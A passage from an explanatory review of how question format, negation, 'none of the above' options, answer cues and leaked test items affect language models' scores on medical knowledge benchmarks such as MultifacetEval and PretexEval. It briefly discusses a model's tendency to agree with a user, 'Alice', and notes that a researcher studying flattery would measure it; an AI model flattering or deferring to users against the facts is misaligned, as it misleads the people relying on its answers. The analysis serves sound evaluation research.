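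A = p/m + (1 − p)/m = 1/m

With five options, a model scores exactly chance, 20%, whether it always agrees (p = 1), never agrees, or agrees half the time.

The weights also make revision scores easier to interpret for a model that knows some of the facts. Suppose the model answers correctly when it knows the fact and agrees with Alice when it doesn't. It then gets every question right when Alice is right, but only the ones it knows when she is wrong. If it knows a share k of the facts, its weighted score is 1/5 + 4k/5, the same as it would score on five-option multiple choice if it guessed at random when it didn't know. Agreeing with Alice when it doesn't know the fact therefore can't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo scored 10 points lower on revision questions.

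The mastery rate needs no weights, because a model that always agrees never passes the rectification facet.

### If a model either knows or guesses

The know-or-guess model, a very simple theory of test-taking, makes it possible to predict one form's score from another's. It assumes that a test-taker knows some facts perfectly and guesses blindly at the rest. If k is the share of facts known, accuracy on questions with m options is:

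accuracy = k + (1 − k)/m

GPT-3.5-turbo scored 60.4% on five-option questions, so k = (0.604 − 0.2)/0.8, or 50.5%. This equals its chance-corrected accuracy, so correcting for chance amounts to estimating k.

On this theory, lucky guesses account for only about ten points of the fall in mastery. The model would pass all four facets for the 50.5% of facts it knew and for almost none of the others, since it is very unlikely to guess all four correctly. Its mastery rate would therefore fall from 60.4% to about 51%, but both readings of the published result are far below that.

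The theory also overpredicts the true-false score. A model that knows 50.5% of the facts and guesses at random on the rest should get about 75% right, but GPT-3.5-turbo got 62.2%. However, half of its true-false questions were negated, and none of its multiple-choice questions were. If negation caused the whole shortfall, the model would have scored 75% on the plain statements and about chance (49%) on the negated ones.

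MultiDiseK provides a check because half of its questions in each form are negated. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.1% on the four-option questions, which implies that it knew 65% of the facts and should have scored 83% on the true-false questions. It scored 63.7%. Gemini-pro should have scored 88% but scored 77.0%. These shortfalls can't come from negation appearing in only one form, though negation may still be harder to handle in a statement than in a question with options.

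### Why choosing is easier than judging

Perhaps the weakest assumption of the know-or-guess model is that nobody has partial knowledge. A student who can rule out three of the five options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. Chance correction turns that 50% into 0.375, as if the student knew over a third of the facts perfectly, though they may not be sure of any.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, allows for such partial knowledge. It treats the evidence for each option as a number that varies from question to question. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) sets out the standard version for multiple choice. The evidence for a wrong option follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence for the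 right option follows the same curve shifted upwards by a distance d′ ("d prime"). A larger d′ means better knowledge, and at d′ = 0 the test-taker can't tell the right option from a wrong one.

The test-taker picks the option with the most evidence. The probability of being right is:

P(choosing correctly) = ∫ φ(x − d′) [Φ(x)]ᵐ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The first factor is the likelihood that the right option has evidence x, and the second is the probability that all m − 1 wrong options have less. Adding up the product of the two over every possible x gives the accuracy. With five options, GPT-3.5-turbo's 60.4% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.34.

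A true-false question offers nothing to compare the statement with, so the test-taker needs a threshold, t, and answers "true" if the evidence is above it. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describes the same situation for a witness who sees a single suspect and must decide whether the face is familiar enough. If half the statements are true, accuracy is:

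P(judging correctly) = ½ [Φ(d′ − t) + Φ(t)]

The first term is the share of true statements accepted, and the second is the share of false statements rejected. Accuracy is highest when the threshold is halfway between the two curves, at t = d′/2, where it equals Φ(d′/2), or 75% for a d′ of 1.34.

Suppose a question instead shows one true and one false statement and asks which is true. The chance level is again 50%, but a test-taker with the same knowledge now scores Φ(d′/√2), or 83%, which is eight points higher than when it judges each statement alone.

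That doesn't yet explain GPT-3.5-turbo's 62.2%. Even with partial knowledge, the theory predicts 75% for a well-placed threshold, the same as the know-or-guess model. The actual result is a further 13 points lower, and there are at least two possible explanations.

The model's threshold for accepting a statement as true may be too strict or too lenient. With a d′ of 1.34, accuracy falls to 62% if the model accepts only about 27% of true statements while rejecting 97% of false ones. It also falls to 62% if the model accepts 97% of true statements but rejects only about 27% of false ones. Hildenbrand and Wiley cite evidence that people lean toward accepting, marking statements true more often than false. GPT-3.5-turbo's rejection of its own multiple-choice answer is consistent with a threshold that is too strict, but one example can't establish a general bias.

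The other possibility is that the evidence for all the options on a question rises and falls together. One case history may be so vague that every diagnosis seems doubtful, while another makes several of them sound plausible. These shifts cancel out when a model compares options, since they affect all of them equally. They don't cancel out when it compares a single statement with a fixed threshold. If the shared variation has standard deviation s, the best possible accuracy on true-false questions becomes:

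P(judging correctly) = Φ(d′ / (2√(1 + s²)))

This figure would fall to 62% only if s were about 1.9, nearly twice the variation specific to each option. This is a version of the earlier example in which the best option had a 40% chance of being right.

Separate results for true and false statements would help to tell these explanations apart. Memory researchers routinely report them, using two measures that *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* defines:

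d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of true statements accepted, FA is the share of false statements accepted, and z is the inverse of Φ. A value of c far from zero indicates a misplaced threshold. If c is near zero but d′ is much lower than in multiple choice, shared variation is the better explanation. The accuracies in the MultifacetEval tables combine true and false statements, so they are not enough to calculate c or d′.

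People too can lose more from judging items one at a time than the simple theory predicts. The theory predicts the same d′ in both kinds of test. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes* reports that both younger and older adults had a higher d′ when they chose between items than when they answered yes or no to each one. Bradley and Massof caution that researchers generally don't know which version of the theory is accurate for a given task. That applies even more to language models, so the figures above illustrate how the shortfall could arise and don't measure anything inside GPT-3.5-turbo.

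### Separating knowledge from question form

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality and intelligence tests long before anyone tested language models. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method used to measure it. A tester who uses only one method can't separate the two.

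Their solution was to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and put the correlations between all the scores in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They looked for four things in it:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
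3. They should preferably also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method.

Many tests of the time failed badly. In a 1930s study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A child's score depended much more on the method of measurement than on the trait.

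MultiDiseK could be used to build such a matrix. The traits could be knowledge of symptoms, affected body parts, drugs and operations, and the methods could be the four question forms, giving 16 scores for every model. If knowledge of drugs is a real and distinct quantity, multiple-choice scores on drugs should correlate with true-false scores on drugs, and more strongly than with true-false scores on symptoms. If instead multiple-choice scores on drugs and symptoms correlate with each other but not with the true-false scores, the form of the question matters more than the subject. However, thirteen models are too few for precise correlations, and large models tend to do better at everything, which would raise all the correlations.

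Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. A model that gives the same answer to a reworded multiple-choice question is reliable, but its score may still be due to the multiple-choice format.

The trait a test should measure depends on the tester's purpose. A tendency to agree with Alice distorts a test of medical knowledge, but a researcher studying flattery in chatbots would want to measure that tendency.

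When two methods agree poorly, Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to consider that neither method measures the trait, that only one does, or that the trait is not a single thing. For a language model, the last explanation would mean that picking levodopa from a list and judging a sentence about levodopa depend on largely separate abilities, so no single score could describe how well the model knows the drug.

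## Choosing the best option without knowing the answer

Ruling out the other drugs is only one way to pick levodopa from a list without knowing that it treats Parkinson's disease. Each way depends on a particular feature of the question, which researchers can change to see how far the score falls.

| Shortcut | How it works on the levodopa question | Change that removes the help |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Warfarin, isoniazid and metformin treat other conditions, so levodopa is left | Withhold the options |
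| Familiar pairing | "Levodopa" and "Parkinson's" often appear together in medical texts | Replace levodopa with "None of the other answers" |
| Cue in the options | The right option is the longest, or the odd one out | Make the options alike in length and kind |
| Leaked question | The question and its key were in the training text | Use unpublished questions, or reword old ones and shuffle the options |

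Eliminating options and recognizing familiar pairings both draw on some medical knowledge, but a model can recognize a pairing without knowing how the two things are related. Medical texts mention haloperidol, an antipsychotic, alongside Parkinson's disease because the drug can cause similar symptoms. A model that relies on familiarity could choose haloperidol as a treatment for Parkinson's.

### Answering from the options alone

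Researchers can look for cues in the options by hiding the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on three datasets, showing them only the options. The models beat a majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, by up to 33 percentage points. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models. Without the questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a grade-school science benchmark, where guessing would score about 25%.

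One question in that benchmark asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine from the options alone, on the grounds that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

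Most of the written reasoning that Balepur and colleagues examined was less superficial, with models recalling facts about the options, ruling out false statements or trying to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Reasoning based on shallow cues was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

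A model that can pick the right option without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given. Subtracting its options-only score from its normal score therefore doesn't show how much it knows. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) compared models on a set of questions that penalises ignoring the question, and concluded that their rankings did not mainly reflect options-only shortcuts. This gives more support to the rankings than to individual scores as measures of how good a model is.

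### Leaked questions

Leaks are unlikely to be the main reason for high medical scores, since models do about as well on exam questions published after their training ended. To look for leaks of individual questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models (nearly all from 2025 or 2026) only the answer options from 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model judged whether the reconstructions matched the originals. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time.

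In the normal format, the models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Their average on all the questions was 82.3%, so leaving out the questions they could reconstruct would lower the average by 1.3 points. Even that difference may not come from leaks, because questions that are easier to answer are also easier to reconstruct. But a model may remember the answer to a question it can't reconstruct, and this test would miss that.

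In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) estimated how much six models had seen of the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of the Polish medical and dental finals. If leaks were common, the estimates should have been much lower for 2026 than for the earlier editions, but they weren't.

Rewording a question is a noisier check. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded questions about long documents while keeping the meaning the same. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, which could mean that it had memorised the original wording. But Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. Because rewording can also raise a score, a fall is weak evidence of a leak.

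### Taking the options away

Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the same questions without options, so models could not eliminate options or use cues in them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options.

Blind guessing explains about 6 of the 31 points lost. The know-or-guess formula implies that a model scoring 82.3% on four-option questions knows 76.4% of the answers. Some of the remaining loss comes from questions that make no sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, but countless statements about it are true.

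Lasik and colleagues tried to keep only questions that can stand alone without their answer options. The best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 63.1% on these questions with the options removed and 75.1% on the exams in their ordinary format. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but the 12-point gap suggests that questions unsuited to being asked without options account for a good part of the 31 points.

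The evidence on how much models rely on elimination is mixed. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) stress-tested models on medical questions with the images removed. Replacing one distractor with "Unknown" raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points, as if the models immediately discarded that option and chose among the rest. But replacing distractors with irrelevant options from other questions lowered accuracy, though it should have made elimination even easier. Perhaps the original distractors had helped the models recognise the question or work out what the image showed.

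Models also reject options for bad reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined the reasons four models gave on a Spanish exam for specialist training. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers involved rejecting a distractor for a wrong reason. However, asking for reasons lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 77% to 62%, so the stated reasons may not reflect how the model normally chooses.

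### "None of the other answers"

A model can't rely on a familiar pairing of question and answer once that answer is removed from the options. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right answer. The question contains no clue to this option, so a model has to reject all the others to choose it with good reason. They made this change to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark with 57 subjects, and to 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams.

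On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the entrance exams. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5-turbo from 66% to 9%.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues see two signs of leaked questions in their results. The first is that scores fell more on the public benchmark. But the two sets also differ in subject and level, and some entrance questions have only three options, which leaves fewer to reject. The second, they say, is that scores fell more in a question's original language than in translation, but their averages show the opposite. Scores on MMLU, written in English, fell slightly more in Spanish (58.4% against 56.9%), and scores on the Spanish entrance exams fell slightly more in English (50.2% against 49.8%).

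Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. In one example, the original right answer was "Reassurance", so the model had to recognise that none of the other suggestions was appropriate. Six models answered both versions of each question, reasoning step by step.

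| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% (63 of 68) | 83.82% (57) | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% (65) | 79.41% (54) | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% (60) | 61.76% (42) | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% (63) | 58.82% (40) | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% (58) | 48.53% (33) | 36.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% (55) | 42.65% (29) | 38.24 |

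These figures come from the article's table, but its text attributes three of the falls to different models. The falls are also imprecise because there were only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1, for example, runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The limits of all six intervals are multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, so they seem to come from a slightly different set of questions.

Scores fell the least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered 63 questions correctly in the original format, but ended 17 questions apart in the new one.

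### Is rejecting every option simply harder?

Bedi and colleagues argue that the replacement leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that reasons should score the same on both versions. A lower score on the new one would suggest that it was matching patterns. This is a fair expectation for a model that works out the answer before looking at the options. But someone with partial knowledge will do worse on the new version even without pattern matching, because they have to find every remaining option bad enough to reject. In the original, they only had to judge the right option better than the others.

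Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much harder this is. If a test-taker rejects any option whose evidence is below a threshold t, the probability of rejecting all m − 1 wrong options is:

P(rejecting all) = [Φ(t)]ᵐ⁻¹

If each question has four options, GPT-4o's original score of 85.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.15. With the threshold halfway between the two curves, at about 1.08, GPT-4o would reject a given wrong option 86% of the time and all three wrong options 64% of the time. So the theory predicts that the score will fall from 85% to 64% with no change in knowledge.

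The same calculation predicts 81% for o3-mini, which scored 79%, and 75% for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 84%. The harder task could therefore explain the whole fall for both reasoning models. The other four models scored 6 to 16 points below the prediction, so the harder task explains at least half of their fall, but not all of it. These predictions are illustrations, since nobody knows the models' thresholds.

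Part of what remains may be a bias against the new option. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 9% on MMLU, too far below the 25% expected from random guessing for ignorance alone to explain. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from exams that "none of the others" is seldom right. A model may also pick the best of the remaining options, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests.

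Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, found the same behaviour on questions where the models' knowledge was not in doubt. They gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o got every sum right when one option was correct. When neither was, it still always picked one, though it was arguably just following the instruction.

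Training can encourage this obedience. In the same test, the basic version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected or gave the true sum 99% of the time, but only 16% after training on human preferences. But the effect varies. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after its developers trained it to follow instructions, then rose to 100% after preference training.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by 30–50% when "None of the above" was the right answer, but stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong option, so the phrase's presence alone does not explain the drop. The drop was 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and see that it is missing, while an ethics question often requires it to compare the options.

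People find these questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite an education study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the correct answer. This drop of about 20 points is larger than o3-mini's in the medical test and smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though the questions were different.

They also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions that included "None of the above" as an option. Its accuracy when this option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed (63.2% to 63.6%). It had apparently learned to handle the format without learning more facts. But it also began to choose the option too often, and its accuracy when "None of the above" was a distractor fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

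These results suggest that many right answers in the original format depended on comparing the options, and that the models could not have reached them by working out the answer first. The results don't support attributing the whole drop in scores to pattern matching.

### Shuffled, extra and missing options

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested several changes on the same models. They took questions that the models had already answered correctly from four clinical benchmarks, including MedQA, and measured how often the answers stayed correct, which they call consistency.

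The eight models were GPT-o1 and GPT-o1-mini, three ordinary models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B) and a reasoning version of each of those three. Their original MedQA scores ranged from 54% to 92%. The researchers sampled 100 questions for the five larger models that all five had answered correctly, and gave the three smaller models questions that all eight had answered correctly.

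Each of the three changes came in two versions, the second with fewer clues:

- The researchers shuffled the options, then added enough unrelated ones to make 26.
- They turned the question into a true-false judgement with the original options still visible, then hid the options.
- They replaced the right option with "None of the above", then removed that option and told the model to give this reply if nothing on the list was correct.

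Shuffling hardly affected the larger models. With 26 options, only the larger models without reasoning training lost some consistency. The smaller models became much less consistent in both versions. In the true-false format, most larger models still labelled true answers correctly when the options were visible. Without the options, GPT-o1 and QwQ-32B, the reasoning version of Qwen, rejected many true answers but stayed fairly consistent on false ones. Llama-3.3-70B and its reasoning version did worse on false ones.

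Removing the right answer had the broadest effect. All the models became substantially less consistent, even when "None of the above" was a listed option. When it appeared only in the instruction, most models were consistent on fewer than 40% of the questions.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorised answers, since shuffling shouldn't matter to a model that applies its knowledge. But the small models may instead have preferred certain letters or guessed right the first time, and either would make their answers less consistent after shuffling. They were more consistent on the true-false versions than on the shuffled questions, so they had probably learned many of the facts. The researchers also point out that selecting questions that several models had answered correctly favours easy ones, so consistency on a full exam may be lower.

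### Models from 2026

Newer models still do worse when "none of the above" replaces the correct option. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this change to 2,382 questions from four clinical datasets in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*. The 23 models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and 21 of them lost accuracy. Gemma4-31B fell from 82.3% to 65.9%, Qwen3.8-27B from 78.6% to 68.4% and the medical model Baichuan-M3-235B from 72.1% to 51.1%. Gemma4-31B chose "none of the above" for only 70.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Sensitivity to the order of the options can't explain much of this, since reordering them changed Gemma4-31B's accuracy by less than a point across a wider set of 15 datasets.

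If "none of the above" is always the right answer, a model that always chooses it scores 100%. In the Polish study, Lasik and colleagues made several changes to the exam questions, including replacing the correct answer with "None of the answers is correct". MediPhi was the only model whose score rose on the altered Polish questions, and they traced the gain to its habit of choosing that option.

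*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) avoided this problem by mixing 250 unchanged MedQA questions with 250 whose correct option had been removed. The models could decline to answer. When the correct option was missing, GPT-5.4 still chose an answer 64% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 81% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55%.

When the researchers then told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct, the rates fell to 42%, 65% and 48%. For four of the five models, accuracy on intact questions fell by only about one point on average across MedQA and a similar African benchmark. The instruction added no medical knowledge, so much of the original failure came from the models' tendency to answer rather than abstain.

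Some of the remaining failures may be due to flawed questions. The clinician in the earlier MedQA test accepted only 68 of 100 such changes. Handler and colleagues describe no similar check, so some of their 250 supposedly unanswerable questions probably still had a defensible answer.

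## True-false and negated questions

On a four-option question, a model can weigh the options against each other. On a true-false question, it must judge a single statement, and its threshold for answering "true" may be too strict or too lenient. It may also favour one answer regardless of the statement, or overlook a "not". Each of these faults can lower a true-false score, though none is a gap in medical knowledge. A wrong answer key can also lower the score, which is a real risk when researchers turn exam questions into true-false statements.

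### Best-answer questions convert badly

Suppose an exam describes a 30-year-old woman with iron-deficiency anaemia and asks for the most likely cause. The options are heavy periods, coeliac disease, gout and asthma, and the right answer is heavy periods. A simple method for making true-false questions turns each option into a statement, then labels it true if the option was right and false if it was wrong. If the researchers also drop the words "most likely", the second option becomes "Coeliac disease could explain her anaemia". The method labels this statement false, but it is true, because coeliac disease is a well-known cause of iron deficiency.

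Keeping "most likely" avoids that error, but the label can still be wrong if the options leave out the most likely cause. Suppose the exam had offered migraine in place of heavy periods. Coeliac disease would then be the right option, and the recipe would label "The most likely cause of her anaemia is coeliac disease" true. Most doctors would call that statement false, because heavy periods are a much more common cause at her age. Questions about the best next step have the same problem, since the best available step may not be among the five options.

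The true-false questions that MultifacetEval takes from MedQA keep the exam's wording, so they run the second risk. It may also explain why GPT-o1 and QwQ-32B rejected many right answers when Wen and colleagues hid the other options. A knowledgeable test-taker who kept thinking of better answers than the one shown would reject right answers, but so would one whose threshold for accepting an answer is too strict.

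### PretexEval: eight statements about one fact

In their second test method, PretexEval, Zhou and colleagues avoid exam questions and start from medical databases. A database entry links two things by a relation, and logicians write it as R(h, t). Here h might be Parkinson's disease, t levodopa, and R the relation "has as a common medication". The researchers change the form of this statement in three ways:

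- Inversion expresses the same relation from the other end, as R⁻¹(t, h).
- Instantiation applies the general fact to a patient.
- Double negation uses the rule that "not not R" means the same as R. The model sees only the version with one "not", and should reject it.

Each change can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 statements. With the researchers' templates for drugs, the eight statements about levodopa are:

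| Change | Plain version (true) | Negated version (false) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Levodopa is a common medication for Parkinson's disease. | Levodopa is not a common medication for Parkinson's disease. |
| Inversion | Common medications for treating Parkinson's disease include levodopa. | Common medications for treating Parkinson's disease do not include levodopa. |
| Instantiation | If a patient has Parkinson's disease, levodopa can be used to treat their condition. | Patients with Parkinson's disease do not commonly use levodopa for treatment. |
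| Both | If levodopa can be used to treat a patient's condition, they may have Parkinson's disease. | Patients who can be treated with levodopa are unlikely to have Parkinson's disease. |

Llama3-70B then rewords each statement without changing its basic structure. For every true entry, the researchers also make a false one by swapping in a random wrong item, such as a drug for another disease, which reverses the eight correct answers. Unlike a knowledge point in MultiDiseK, each entry concerns a single drug, so a model that gets only some of the eight right has treated the same fact inconsistently.

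PretexEval reports two scores. Average accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and joint accuracy is a mastery rate, the share of facts for which a model gets all eight statements right. Random guessing would average 50% but get all eight right for only one fact in 256.

The facts come from two knowledge bases, DiseK, which is the table of common diseases behind MultiDiseK, and MedLAMA, which covers 17 biomedical relations in this test, such as which gene encodes which protein. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Gemma-7B, two sizes each of Llama2, Llama3 and Vicuna, and the medical models ClinicalCamel, Meditron and Med42. To save money, they tested GPT-4o on only 200 facts from each knowledge base. Before each question, the models saw five solved examples with the same relation and the same kind of change. The models answered without reasoning first.

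### What the eight statements change

The table shows average accuracy on DiseK, in points above the 50% chance level. The first column of scores uses a single template statement per fact. The second, a control, uses eight paraphrases of each fact written by Llama3-70B.

| Model | One template statement | Eight free rewordings | PretexEval's eight statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 29.9 | 26.7 |
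| Llama3-70B | 29.7 | 28.2 | 20.9 |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | 24.5 | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 23.5 | 17.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama2-70B | 20.5 | 17.3 | 9.0 |

GPT-4o lost 4.6 points and Llama3-70B lost 8.8, while GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama2-70B lost more than half of their lead over chance. GPT-4o's loss is uncertain because a score from 200 statements has a margin of error of about five points. Testing with a single statement also understated differences between models. ClinicalCamel, a version of Llama2-70B trained on medical text, outscored the original by 4 points on the template statements and by 7 on the eight variants.

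The control matters most for joint accuracy, because joint accuracy would fall with any eight questions. With one statement per fact, it was about the same for the rewordings and the structural variants. As more statements were added, it fell for both, but much faster for the structural variants. Both sets had the same number of questions, so the number can't explain the difference. Joint accuracy fell more slowly for GPT-4o and Llama3-70B than for the other models.

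However, the two groups of eight also differ in their correct answers. All eight rewordings of a true fact are presumably true, so a model that answers "true" to everything gets full marks for every true fact and a joint accuracy of 50%. On the structural variants, where half of the answers are "false", the same model gets zero. Part of the faster fall may therefore come from models that lean towards one answer. A multiple-choice version of the test is a partial check, since a model can't answer it by always saying "true". It asks for the item missing from a statement, or for the least likely item if the statement is negated. Joint accuracy fell similarly on this version.

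Some labels are doubtful in PretexEval too, even though it uses no exam questions. One template turns a disease's common symptom into a claim that a patient with the symptom is very likely to have the disease. Fever is a common symptom of malaria, but most people with a fever don't have malaria, so a model that correctly rejects the claim is marked wrong. Such errors have little effect on GPT-4o's average accuracy. The published averages imply that it scored 76.6% on the four instantiated statements, which include this template, and 76.8% on the other four. They affect joint accuracy more, because a single wrong label is enough to deny a model credit for a fact it knows.

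#### Which change costs most

Zhou and colleagues also added the changes separately. On DiseK, inversion and instantiation alone barely changed the larger models' scores and sometimes raised them. Adding negated statements lowered GPT-4o's average from 29.3 points above chance to 25.8, Llama3-70B's from 27.8 to 22.3, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 17.1 to 9.0.

These averages understate the effect because they mix plain and negated statements. The researchers also give the average for plain statements (direct and inverted) and the average after adding a negated version of each. Doubling the second figure and subtracting the first gives the score on the negated statements alone. GPT-4o drops from 79.8% on plain statements to 73.8% on negated ones, Llama3-70B from 77.5% to 67.1%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 68.1% to 51.1%, which is about chance. GPT-3.5-turbo's difficulty with negation probably explains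 a good part of its unexpectedly low true-false scores in MultifacetEval.

Rewording also lowers scores. Without Llama3-70B's rewording, GPT-4o's score on the eight DiseK variants rises from 26.7 to 30.4 points above chance, a slightly larger gain than from removing all three structural changes. For Llama3-70B, the structural changes lower the score by more than twice as much as the rewording does.

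In a small experiment, the researchers trained Llama3-8B on the statements derived from 200 database entries and tested it on 200 others. Its performance improved by about 20%. Training on four of the eight kinds of statement improved its performance on the other four by about 30%. Since the two sets of entries were different, the model probably didn't learn many of the tested facts during training. It more likely learned how to judge this kind of statement, which suggests that some of its earlier errors were not due to missing facts.

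### Inversion and the reversal curse

It may seem surprising that inversion hurts performance so little, because *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The researchers used invented celebrities so that the models couldn't have seen the facts before. One training sentence, quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), names Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model trained only on sentences with her name first may be able to complete a sentence about her but not name the film's director.

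The two results are compatible. A model has to produce a name to answer who directed the film. An inverted true-false statement already contains both the disease and the drug, so the model only has to recognise that they belong together. Medical writers also discuss common diseases and drugs in both orders, which was not the case for the invented celebrities. PretexEval therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can name a disease when given only the drug.

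Later work supports the idea that the direction of the training text matters. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on facts stated in one direction can't answer questions that reverse them. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), because many facts are rare in any collection of text. They also trained models on text with the word order reversed but names left intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions.

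A model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned two things instead of one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only if the training made the model predict the name it would later have to produce, and the model seemed to store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries. Success in one direction may therefore be weak evidence of success in the other, even though a person would consider both the same fact.

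A wrong answer to a reversed question doesn't always mean the model lacks the reversed fact, though. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that letting GPT-5 think before answering helped it recall facts it had already stored. Thinking first raised its score by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

Researchers must also choose the reversed statement carefully. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid inverse. "Levodopa treats Parkinson's disease" implies "Parkinson's disease is treatable with levodopa", but "malaria usually causes fever" doesn't imply "fever usually means malaria", which is the mistake in PretexEval's symptom template.

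### From "birds cannot fly" to "not the capital of Spain"

Negation, the change that lowered scores most in PretexEval, was a problem for language models long before chatbots. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a "not" into each sentence of LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. BERT, an early model that predicts missing words, completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly". On one set of about 20,000 facts, the larger version of BERT gave the same first choice for the plain and negated sentences 45% of the time, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time.

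This test was harsh because the models had to fill every blank. BERT could also learn negation with suitable training. Kassner and Schütze invented 200 subjects with properties such as "good" and "bad", and trained BERT to label sentences about them as true or false. BERT then labelled every new sentence correctly, including the negated ones. They suspected that ordinary training had failed to teach BERT negation because negated sentences are much rarer in text than affirmative ones.

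*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which larger models were, if anything, less sensitive to negation than smaller ones until developers trained them to follow instructions. In the paper's own tests, accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not", even when the meaning was the same. PretexEval's templates use both forms, so some of its negated statements may be harder than others.

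Medical models that read images also have trouble with negation. In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), MedGemma answered 82.4% of 5,000 questions correctly, but only 43.1% of those with an explicit negation.

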